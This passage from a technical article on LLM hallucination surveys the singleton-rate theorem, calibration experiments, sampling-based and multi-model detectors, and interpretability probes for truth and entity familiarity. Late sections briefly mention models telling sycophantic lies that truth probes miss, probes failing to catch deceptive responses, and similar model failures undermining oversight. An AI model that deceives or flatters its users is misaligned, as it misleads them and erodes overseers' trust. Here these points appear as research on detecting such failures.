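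This example assumes a model with a perfect memory and sensible guesses, but the theorem covers every learning algorithm. Birthdays missing from the training data cannot have influenced the training, so it is as if each one were drawn at random afterward. The true date is equally likely to be any of the 365, regardless of how the model has scored them, so on average the model gets half of the test wrong for these people. Changing the architecture or adding computing power cannot improve on that.

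The general theorem also subtracts a term for sampling error, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. With N = 1,000 statements, this term is greater than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With 100 million, it is about 1.5 percentage points.

This limit applies to one column in the table of ways to arrive at an answer, the column for dates that are not in the training data. For those dates, no method can tell a lucky guess from a fabrication using the training data alone. The theorem does not limit how well a model can tell the two columns apart, so a model could recognise that it has never read a person's birthday even though it could not say which date was right.

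### Why pretraining favours calibration

The bound is informative only when δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make it so. They consider multiplying all the model's probabilities above the threshold by the same factor, then rescaling all its probabilities to total 100%. They show that δ is the rate at which the training loss would change as that factor first moves away from 1. If δ were far from zero, a slight adjustment would improve the model's predictions, and training should already have made that change. They also reprint plots from OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

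A model that is never wrong about unseen people must therefore be miscalibrated, but a miscalibrated model can still make errors. Suppose the model in the example answered "7 March" with complete confidence for everyone it had not read about. Its δ would be about 20% and the bound would fall to zero, but it would still be wrong about nearly all of them. To avoid these errors, it would have to move probability from its guesses to "I don't know".

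### Experiments with repeated facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the singleton rate, miscalibration and hallucination vary together. They began with bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 film facts from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They changed the singleton rate by varying how often facts repeated, while keeping the amount of data fixed.

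As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%. These results fit the bound only because miscalibration also rose. The size of each effect varied considerably with the model and the data, so Miao and Kearns do not treat the bound as a formula for predicting hallucination rates.

They then deliberately miscalibrated some models. In one set of tests with 5,000 training statements, they counted the word pairs in 312 of the statements twice, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. The singleton rate of the original data stayed the same. The effect vanished when they duplicated all the statements, because the relative frequencies were then the same as in the original data.

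Miao and Kearns repeated the experiment with small neural language models and 10,000 invented biographies. They got their strongest result with T5-small, a Google model, on data with a singleton rate of about 28%. Late in training, they began to show it a random 5% of the examples ten times as often as the rest, and hallucination fell by roughly 40%.

The results were weaker for GPT-2, which is probably the better guide to current chatbots because most of them share its "decoder-only" design. Repeating examples early in training reduced its hallucination by 8–10%, but repeating them late made it worse. Repeating them both early and late gave no improvement in any of the models.

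The repetition probably works by changing what the model writes about. Miao and Kearns suggest that it concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well, so the model produces fewer uncertain statements. They measured hallucination in free writing, where the output can stay on safer subjects, whereas a question about a particular person's birthday fixes the subject. On prompted questions, T5-small's error rate dipped slightly after the change and then levelled off, but with ordinary training it kept falling. The repetition therefore lowered the hallucination rate but prevented some further improvement in recall.

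Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may mention the repeated facts too readily, and that heavy duplication could interfere with learning general rules. They suggest that repeating only the singletons might work better, because these facts are the most vulnerable to hallucination. That may be true of real models, which are bad at retaining facts they have seen only once, but it does not follow from the theorem, which concerns errors about facts the model has never seen. In a real corpus, repeating singletons would also reinforce any one-off falsehoods among them.

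### When an unseen statement can be a good guess

A model that avoided fabrication by never producing unseen statements would also make no discoveries. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to discoveries, which it defines as true statements absent from the training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, discoveries have near-zero probability because no unseen statement looks more plausible than another. Uzunoglu and colleagues relax this by adding a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but does not settle, each with a probability of being true between α and β.

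On the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, a model makes one discovery for each hallucination on average. For a birthday, the chance is 1/365, so the ratio is one discovery to 364 hallucinations. Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove that expected discoveries cannot exceed β times the sum of the singleton rate, the miscalibration and a sampling term. A high singleton rate therefore allows both discoveries and hallucinations.

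In one experiment, two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, were trained to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. The training data came from the November 2024 version of a materials database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, both models recovered more of the new formulas. The same happened in a second task involving edits to DNA sequences. When gpt-oss-20b was tested on unseen materials from the older version of the database, hallucinations increased along with discoveries.

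Variety in the training data could also explain this result, since data with more singletons is usually more varied. Uzunoglu and colleagues checked this by fixing the number of different chemical systems at 5,000 among 10,000 examples, and discoveries still increased with the singleton rate. When they trained gpt-oss-20b on the same data three or five times, discoveries no longer tracked the singleton rate. Miscalibration grew with it instead, which is consistent with their theory.

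In the materials task, a singleton is a combination of elements that appears once. One combination can include several materials, so these singletons differ from the single facts discussed so far. The experiment therefore shows that unusual examples help a model generalise in a field with strong regularities. Birthdays have no such regularities, so reading more obituaries would not help a model guess the next person's birthday.

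### What the theorem leaves out

The minimum error rate applies to base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. Kalai and colleagues allow a base model to say "I don't know", but a calibrated one says it only as often as the training text does for the same question, and people who write about someone's birthday usually know the date. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that a model is unlikely to produce a continuation such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" if its training data contains no such retractions. A model can therefore lack an answer much more often than it says so. Post-training can change this, although the usual ways of grading models discourage the change.

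The theory is also simpler than real training. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that facts overlap, and that having several facts in one document might make models less likely to hallucinate than their bound implies. The most important assumption for one-off falsehoods is that the training data contains no errors.

The theorem does not cover falsehoods that a model copies from its training data. Suppose that ten of the 200 people who appear once in the corpus have a misprinted birthday. A model that memorised the corpus perfectly would repeat all ten misprints. If an error means a false statement, the misprints are errors, but they break the theorem's assumption that every statement in the training distribution is valid. The proof needs this assumption to count all the real text below the threshold as valid. If an error instead means a statement with no support in the training data, the assumption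 holds, but the misprints count as valid answers.

Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the data to raise the error rate further, so they regard their minimum as relevant to real corpora. This is plausible. In the example, the misprints affect 1% of the statements, so the model's total error rate would be around 21% instead of 20%. But they don't formally analyze errors copied from the data, and knowing the total would not help anyone find the ten misprints.

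Misprints can also distort the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala count statements that appear once, so a single wrong date for Einstein would add a singleton even though his real birthday appears thousands of times. The same error would make no difference to Kalai and colleagues' count, which covers questions answered only once in the training data. Both methods count the teacher's birthday, which appears in only one obituary, as one singleton whether the date is right or wrong.

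## Judging an answer by repeated sampling and by the model's own confidence

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, which showed that it was guessing. A single answer would not have shown this. Repeated sampling can work despite the statistical limit on unseen facts, because a model that cannot identify the right date may still behave differently when it is guessing.

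Researchers have tried to tell rare facts from one-off falsehoods by looking at the probabilities a model assigns to its words, its assessment of its own answer, and how much its answers vary when someone repeats the question. All of these signals come from the model's output, so none requires a second source.

### The probability of the words

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it chooses one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model begins its answer about the schoolteacher with "12", which had a probability of 0.30, and continues with "March", which had 0.90. The probability of "12 March" was then 27%. A model that had never read the date and guessed evenly would have given each date about 0.3%, so 27% suggests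 that this model has read something about her birthday.

Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For two tokens this is the square root of the product, here 0.52.

Either number measures how likely the model was to write these words, whether or not they are true. It can be too low if the model would always give the same date, because the probability is split among wordings such as "March 12" and "She was born on 12 March". It will be high for a misprint that the model has learned well.

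Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 measures of uncertainty on three post-trained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The four tasks were short questions based on Wikipedia, long articles, questions about invented entities, and answers that had to stick to a supplied text. The plain probability of the answer was among the stronger measures on average, and it takes little compute because it needs only one answer. But no measure was reliable on every task, and how the measures ranked on one task barely predicted how they ranked on another. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the agreement between tasks averaged only 0.09 to 0.13.

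On the short questions, which most resemble a question about a birthday, every family of measures beat chance. On the supplied texts, answer length, with an AUROC of 0.75, predicted hallucination in the 13-billion-parameter model better than any of the 46 measures.

### Asking the model whether it is right

Kadavath and colleagues proposed a more direct approach in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and took the probability of the reply "True" as the model's confidence. This measure, P(True), avoids the problem of wording because the reply is the same word however the answer was phrased. Someone who can see only the model's text, not its probabilities, can estimate P(True) by asking several times and counting how often the reply is "True".

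The results depend heavily on the model. When Agnimo and colleagues tried P(True) on the answers that had to stay faithful to a supplied text, it had an AUROC of 0.63 for the largest of their three models and was uninformative for the other two. A more basic weakness is that the same weights produce both the answer and the judgment of it. If a model generates a false date because it is plausible for a retired teacher, the model may also rate that date as likely to be true.

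### Sampling ten answers and sorting them by meaning

A model's answers can differ from one run to the next because the software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks unlikely ones more often. If the model has learned a date, most of its answers should contain that date, but the dates should vary if it is guessing.

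SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, samples several responses and scores how well they agree. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in the same year, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, where it detected hallucinations better than the alternatives they tried. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, set out the procedure as follows:

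1. Ask the model the same question several times at a fairly high temperature.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own. For each later answer, have a second model check whether it implies the first answer in an existing group and whether that answer implies it in return. If both hold, add the answer to the group. If it fits no group, start a new one.
3. Calculate the share p of the answers in each group, and from these the semantic entropy, −Σ p log₂ p.

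The check runs in both directions because a one-way check could put a vague answer and a precise one in the same group. For example, "12 March" implies "some time in March", but not the reverse.

Suppose ten answers about the schoolteacher all give 12 March in various wordings. They form one group with p = 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is zero, the entropy is zero. If the ten answers give ten different dates, each group has p = 0.1 and contributes 0.1 × 3.32, so the entropy is 3.32 bits. If eight answers give 12 March and two give 21 March, the entropy is 0.72 bits. Entropy cannot exceed 3.32 bits with ten samples, so ten samples cannot distinguish a model choosing among a hundred dates from one guessing among all possible dates.

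Li and colleagues tested this on post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three collections of general questions. The AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78. For one of these models, two variants of SelfCheckGPT scored between 0.55 and 0.69 on the same collections. Signals with scores like these are useful for screening thousands of answers but are weak evidence about any single answer.

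### Asking separately for the authors of a doubtful reference

*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) checks a suspect title by asking the model in three separate sessions who wrote it, then having the same model estimate how far the lists of authors overlap. The method borrows from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions because people who have made up a story together may not have agreed on the details. In one example, the model answers that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists, but lists a completely different set of authors each time.

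In one study, researchers had each of six models produce 1,000 article titles on topics in computer science, then searched the web for exact matches. They found none for 46.8% of GPT-4's titles and for a larger share of the other models' titles. They counted the unmatched titles as hallucinated, meaning that the titles had no basis in the training data. Searching the web is a good substitute for searching the training data here because publishers want people to find their articles. Four experts who checked 100 of GPT-4's titles agreed with the search on at least 99.

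For GPT-4, the overlap between the author lists separated real titles from made-up ones with an AUROC of 0.878. Asking directly whether the paper existed did about as well, at 0.887. Questions about authors did better than the direct question for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two approaches worked best for every model. Neither approach helped much with the smallest models.

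The indirect check fails when a made-up title suggests a likely author. GPT-4 invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and three times attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The opposite error occurs when a model produces a real title but has not retained its authors, and so makes up different names each time. Agrawal and colleagues consider this error less serious because the reader only loses a real reference.

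For rare facts, it would probably be the usual error. We could try the same check on the schoolteacher by asking the model where she taught, since her obituary must have named her school too. If the model named the same school every time, this would be some evidence that it was trained on text about her. But if it named three different schools, it might still have her birthday right, because a model may retain one detail and lose another from an obituary that appeared only once in its training data.

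### True answers that look unstable

All these methods treat variation as a sign of guessing. But a model's answers can also vary because it has only partly retained a fact, for example when it recalls the fact in some contexts but not others. Suppose it gives the teacher's real birthday, 12 March, in three samples out of ten and seven different wrong dates in the rest. The semantic entropy is 2.85 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten samples, so a filter that accepted only consistent answers would reject the correct date.

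Yet the three matching answers are informative. If the model were picking dates evenly from the whole year, the chance that any date would appear three times in ten samples would be about one in a thousand. Entropy gives this little weight because it measures only how spread out the answers are, not how many were possible. Three matches in ten would mean nothing on a yes-or-no question, but with 365 possible answers they suggest that the model either has learned something or tends to guess 12 March. One way to find out which is to ask it for the birthdays of other obscure teachers and see whether 12 March keeps coming up.

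More sampling would help only if the model sometimes produced the right answer, and in extreme cases of hidden knowledge it almost never does.

### False answers that stay the same

Fabrications can also be consistent. Li and colleagues found that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on one set of questions were identical in all ten samples, which gives them a semantic entropy of zero. They tried to solve this by training models on several wordings of each correct answer, hoping that a model that varied its wording more would also vary its meaning when making something up. This worked to some extent. The AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B on one collection rose from 0.73 to 0.84, although ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.80 without the varied wordings.

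Post-training may be making stable falsehoods more common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training. They asked each version 22,267 factual questions at temperature zero and counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Each base model gave 38 to 104 confident wrong answers, and its post-trained version gave 10 to 35 times as many (560 to 2,061).

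These multiples overstate the change for someone looking at a single confident answer, because the post-trained models also gave many more confident answers that were right. The share of confident answers that were wrong still rose from 3–4% in the base models to 11–26% in the post-trained models.

In one family of models whose developers published the intermediate versions, confident errors increased at every stage of post-training, from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on example responses, 621 after training on preferences between responses, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Huang and colleagues argue that preference training has no natural stopping point because it always rewards a wider gap between the preferred response and the rejected one, even when the model has no knowledge to support its choice. In their tests, limiting this gap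 reduced confident errors by only 2.4% after one pass through the training data, but by 35% after eight passes.

They also argue that the changed weights, rather than the chat format used to question post-trained models, account for most of the increase. Their counts do not support this very well. When they removed the chat format, about half of the increase disappeared for Mistral 7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. The counts are also inconsistent, with 1,768 confident errors for Qwen3-8B in one place and 924 in another, so the exact multiples are not very reliable. The direction of the effect is the same in every comparison.

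To test how stable the errors were, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 confident errors from the post-trained Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B and sampled ten new answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. They report that 68.4% of Mistral's errors and 72.3% of Qwen's persisted, though the paper sometimes describes these figures as shares of the errors and sometimes as shares of the samples. The right answer came up only about 7% of the time for Mistral and 6% for Qwen. At a temperature of 1.0, the errors were less stable, but the right answer still appeared only 12% and 11% of the time.

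They then tested which signals could separate 500 confident errors from 500 confident right answers for each model. These are the AUROCs:

| | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Geometric mean of the token probabilities | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Final-layer entropy | 0.686 | 0.732 |

Final-layer entropy is calculated from the probabilities the model gives to all possible next tokens, instead of from the probabilities of groups of answers. If the first token of an answer has a probability of 0.95, the entropy is 0.29 bits when a single other token has the remaining 0.05, and 0.79 bits when a thousand tokens share it equally. Final-layer entropy distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better than agreement does, but hardly better than the token probabilities alone.

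Agreement performed poorly partly because of how the researchers chose the answers. If a three-token answer has a geometric mean probability of 0.95, each new sample at a temperature of 1.0 has at least an 86% chance of repeating it word for word, and a lower temperature makes repetition more likely. Right and wrong answers that pass this threshold will therefore both tend to repeat, which leaves little variation for a consistency check to use. The published results for Qwen are also inconsistent. They give agreement a false-alarm rate of zero at the point where it catches 95% of errors, which would require an AUROC of at least 0.95, but the reported AUROC is low. One figure must be wrong, and the low AUROC fits better with how often the errors persisted.

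Huang and colleagues also say that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in post-trained ones. The 0.51 makes more sense if it applies only to confident answers, since post-trained models of similar size scored 0.66 to 0.78 in the study of varied wordings. In that case, repeated sampling is still a reasonable way to catch low-confidence fabrications, but it does little to show which of a model's most confident answers are wrong.

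Rare facts are especially prone to this problem. Confident errors were most frequent for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. When Mistral was confidently wrong, the first token of the right answer typically ranked 42nd among its options in the collection with more obscure questions, compared with 6th in the collection about better-known subjects. An answer whose first token ranks 42nd might not appear even in a hundred samples.

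All of these models are small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently. When a model fabricated with confidence, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and failed to recall it. The experiment did not separate these two causes, and there may be others.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) isolated the second of these reasons in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They selected trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them after a short preamble, such as one in which a child wants help with a school project. The model then got some of them wrong. The researchers measured its certainty by token probability, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they used the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above the threshold,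 and many right answers were below it.

These confident errors tended to recur on the same questions under a different preamble, about two students preparing for a test, so they were not just random noise. With Mistral 7B on one collection, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for sets of errors picked at random. *HACK* (2025) also separates these errors from those that occur because the model lacks the right answer, and suggests that earlier studies of confident hallucination may have mixed the two.

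The 10–40% figure does not apply to singletons, because a fact that a model has seen only once would seldom pass a selection for consistently correct answers. But the experiment suggests that varying the wording would improve repeated sampling. The models answered correctly under one wording and wrongly under another, so asking a question in several ways can expose errors that repeating the same wording ten times would miss.

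### Agreement between different models

A fabrication that one model repeats consistently may not appear in another, so comparing several models can expose it, as it did with the titles given for Kalai's dissertation. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) turned this into a method in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*. They divide a total of about 40 samples equally among several models, pool the answers and group them by meaning. The largest group gives the answer, and the entropy of the whole pool measures doubt.

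They drew teams from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters. Among 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, pooling raised the AUROC by an average of 1.8% over the best single member with the same number of samples, and 92% of the teams improved. The gain over the middle-ranking member was 5.6%, which may be the fairer comparison when nobody knows in advance which model is best for a task. Only 68% of teams that were evenly matched but not necessarily strong beat their best member on AUROC, partly because the weaker models often disagreed with right answers.

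The tasks were mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, chosen because a program can easily tell when two answers are equivalent. Till and colleagues did not test rare facts. They point out that several models could share a hallucination, perhaps because they were trained on the same incorrect text, and outvote a single model with expert knowledge.

A small calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose five models answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 70% of the time. In the first case, their errors are independent. In the second, all five make the same mistake on 20% of the questions and err independently on the rest, with each model's overall accuracy still at 70%.

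| | Independent errors | Shared errors on 20% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 84% | 79% |
| All five models agree | 17% | 61% |
| The answer is right when all five agree | 99% | 67% |

Majority voting becomes only a little less accurate, but unanimity loses nearly all its value as evidence. In the second case, a unanimous answer is slightly less likely to be right than a single model's answer, because shared mistakes always produce unanimity while independent mistakes usually prevent it.

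How often real models share errors therefore matters. Till and colleagues cite *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that stronger models fail in more similar ways. But in their own experiments, stronger models gained more from teamwork. They suggest that a strong model's hallucinations may be more consistent than a weak model's, which leaves more for the other models in the team to correct.

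For the schoolteacher's birthday, voting has another problem, because most of the models may know nothing about her. Suppose only one model out of five knows the date, and we take ten samples from each. That model gives 12 March every time, while the other four produce 40 different wrong dates. The right date wins with 10 votes out of 50, but the entropy of the pooled answers is almost 5 bits, close to the maximum of 5.6, so the method would give a right answer very low confidence. If one of the other models gives the same wrong date every time, the vote is tied. If two of them always give the same wrong date as each other, that date wins by 20 votes to 10.

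Two models that pick dates evenly and independently would agree once in 365 times, so when two models give the same birthday for an obscure person, they probably have something in common. That could be the obituary, or a tendency to guess certain dates, which the models might share if they learned from similar text. And if the obituary contains the misprint, every model that has retained it will give the same wrong date in every sample.

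## What a model's internal states show: familiarity or truth

A model that has learned a birthday and a model that is making one up may both answer "12 March" with high confidence every time, but the computations behind their answers could differ. Final-layer entropy reflects only the end of that computation, and anyone with a model's weights can record much more of it.

For every token, each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. The layer computes them from the activations of the layer below and, through attention, from those of earlier tokens. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe a common way to read these numbers. Researchers give the model statements they have labelled true or false and save the activations from near the end of each one. They then train a small classifier, called a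 probe, to predict the labels from the activations without seeing the text. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and classifies the statement as true if the total is above a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, often called a "truth direction".

A probe may succeed by using something that is only correlated with its labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features and infer what each one represents from the texts that activate it. They can turn a feature up by adding its direction to the activations while the model runs, or remove it by changing the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. If this changes the model's behaviour, the feature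 has some influence on that behaviour, which a probe's accuracy cannot establish.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to study how Google's Gemma 2 models respond to names. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then searched for features that were active on names from one group but rarely active on names from the other.

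The best of these features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often.

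The researchers tested the features by asking the post-trained version of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, 100 questions about unknown entities. Turning up the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every question, and removing the feature made refusals much rarer. Turning up the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent basketball player, instead of declining. The researchers had found these features in the base model, so post-training seems to have connected refusals to a signal that was already there.

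The features also affect recall. Some of the model's attention heads, which carry information between tokens, move facts from a name to the place where the model writes its answer. These heads gave less weight to unknown names, and turning up the unknown-entity feature made them give less weight to known names too. The intervention in the refusal tests was strong, about twice the size of the activations. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

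The study labeled entities by what the model could recall about them, so "known" means more than that the name has appeared before. But Ferrando and colleagues dropped every entity for which the model got exactly one fact right. Their rule would exclude the schoolteacher if the model had retained only her birthday, and the results do not show which of the two features her name would activate.

### Recognising the name without having the fact

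Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that makes the model say it has too little information to answer is active by default. When a question is about someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress the circuit and the model answers. The unknown name "Michael Batkin" does not suppress it, so the model declines. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

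This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact requested. The name activates the known-entity features, which suppress the refusal, and the model then writes something plausible for that person. For example, when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Some known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them far enough made the model decline instead. It declined the same question about a less prominent researcher without any intervention.

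Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of its results may be artefacts of the tools. The default circuit also probably doesn't fully explain when the model declines to answer, because activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan.

The failure is more likely with obscure real people than with invented ones. An invented name has never appeared in the training text, so recognition should seldom suppress the refusal. But a town councillor may appear in the minutes of a hundred meetings that never give her birthday. Her name could be familiar enough to suppress the refusal, leading the model to make up a date. A model that reliably declines questions about invented names may still fabricate facts about real people. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors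 were most common for subjects with moderately visited Wikipedia pages, which fits this explanation but does not establish it.

The model could make the opposite error with the schoolteacher, declining a question it could have answered. Her name appeared once, in the same obituary as her birthday, so the model might retain the date but hardly recognise the name. Familiarity with a name can mislead in either direction, so a better signal would have to depend on the fact itself.

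### How far truth probes generalise

Truth probes are supposed to provide such a signal. Azaria and Mitchell trained an early set on simple statements about several subjects, then tested them on statements about a subject left out of the training. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B, a Meta model, and got 81–83% accuracy on scientific facts. When they negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%.

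An accuracy well below 50% means the probe has learned something other than truth. It may have learned how well the words of a statement go together, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together with or without "doesn't". Adding the original scientific facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

Later work mostly fixed this failure. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) trained a classifier on both affirmative and negated statements. This separated a general truth direction from one that depends on whether the statement is negated, and the classifier distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that with Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on a set of exam questions than probes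 trained on the questions themselves.

Probes have been harder to transfer between different tasks. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested probes on ten datasets and found that they generalised only between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), from Apple, also concludes that the directions probes find depend on the task. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) partly reconciles the conflicting findings. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all of these domains together did well on each of them. That model therefore has a general truth direction, but a probe trained on one type of truth may not find it.

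These failures matter less for a question about a birthday, because a developer could train a probe on other birthdays. The bigger concern is what the probe detects when it succeeds. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists as a limitation that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an example of a misleading label. Probes trained to recognise deceptive instructions did not consistently identify the responses in which the model lied.

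Orgad and colleagues found that probes predicted whether a model's answer was correct most accurately at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On a collection of trivia questions, probes at these tokens had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral 7B and 0.83 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.75 and 0.79 for the best measure based on the model's output scores. But probes at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, already reached 0.76 and 0.77. Orgad and colleagues suggest that this early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question, which could depend largely on familiarity.

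Orgad and colleagues also found that probes can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, and sometimes favour the right one when the model usually writes a wrong one. Familiarity with the subject cannot explain this, because the subject is the same for both answers. But the probe could be detecting which answer is more strongly associated with the subject in the training data. That would help to spot fabrications, but if the only answer associated with the subject is a misprint, the probe would favour the misprint.

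### Errors built on real associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether probes can recognise a wrong answer that is strongly associated with the subject. A model trained on text that often mentions Barack Obama near "Chicago" may say he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. (The paper's example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, looks like the same kind of error, because he taught there.) By contrast, a model with no information about a person named Brenda Johnston may say she was born in Portland just because it is a plausible birthplace.

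To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to the later tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classified a wrong answer as an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. Out of 12,293 questions, Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 correctly and produced 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations. The table shows how well various signals separated correct answers from each kind of error, measured by AUROC:

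| Signal | Correct answers against unassociated errors | Correct answers against associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views contain no information from inside the model, yet they detected unassociated errors almost as well as the best probe. If most of the errors in a study are of this kind, a "truth" probe can score high by measuring little more than how famous the subject is. On associated errors, page views did not help, and the best probe reached only 0.69, or 0.63 in Mistral 7B. The margin above 0.5 might reflect a weak trace of truth or something simpler, such as which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

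Training the model to decline gave a similar result. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they instead trained it to refuse questions that had led to associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. They conclude that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true.

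Because probes generalise poorly and models make confident errors, Yona and colleagues argue that the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones is often missing even from a model's internal states. They also cite an experiment in which developers could train models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules, but the confessions did not extend to hallucinations. Cheang's results suggest that this argument holds for associated errors but seems too pessimistic for unassociated ones, since a simple probe detected most of them.

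Nearly all the errors about obscure subjects were unassociated. In the group with the fewest page views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors, 5% were right and 1% were associated errors. In the group with the most page views, 34% were unassociated errors, 52% were right and 14% were associated errors. Fabricated birthdays may be especially likely to be unassociated. A wrong birthplace can come from a town that often appears near the person's name, but few names often appear near a wrong birthday. A misprint that the model has learned is an exception, because the wrong date is associated with the name.

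Even so, a probe would have trouble finding the rare right answers. Suppose it rejects 90% of the wrong answers and keeps 80% of the right ones, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.93 allows. Out of 100 answers about the least-viewed subjects, it would keep 4 of the 5 right ones and 9 or 10 of the 95 wrong ones, so about 30% of the answers it kept would be right. That figure is probably too high, because some of the probe's success comes from distinguishing famous subjects from obscure ones, and here all the subjects are obscure. If a larger model recalled more rare facts, a higher proportion of its answers would be right before the probe filtered them.

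### A third class for statements the model cannot judge

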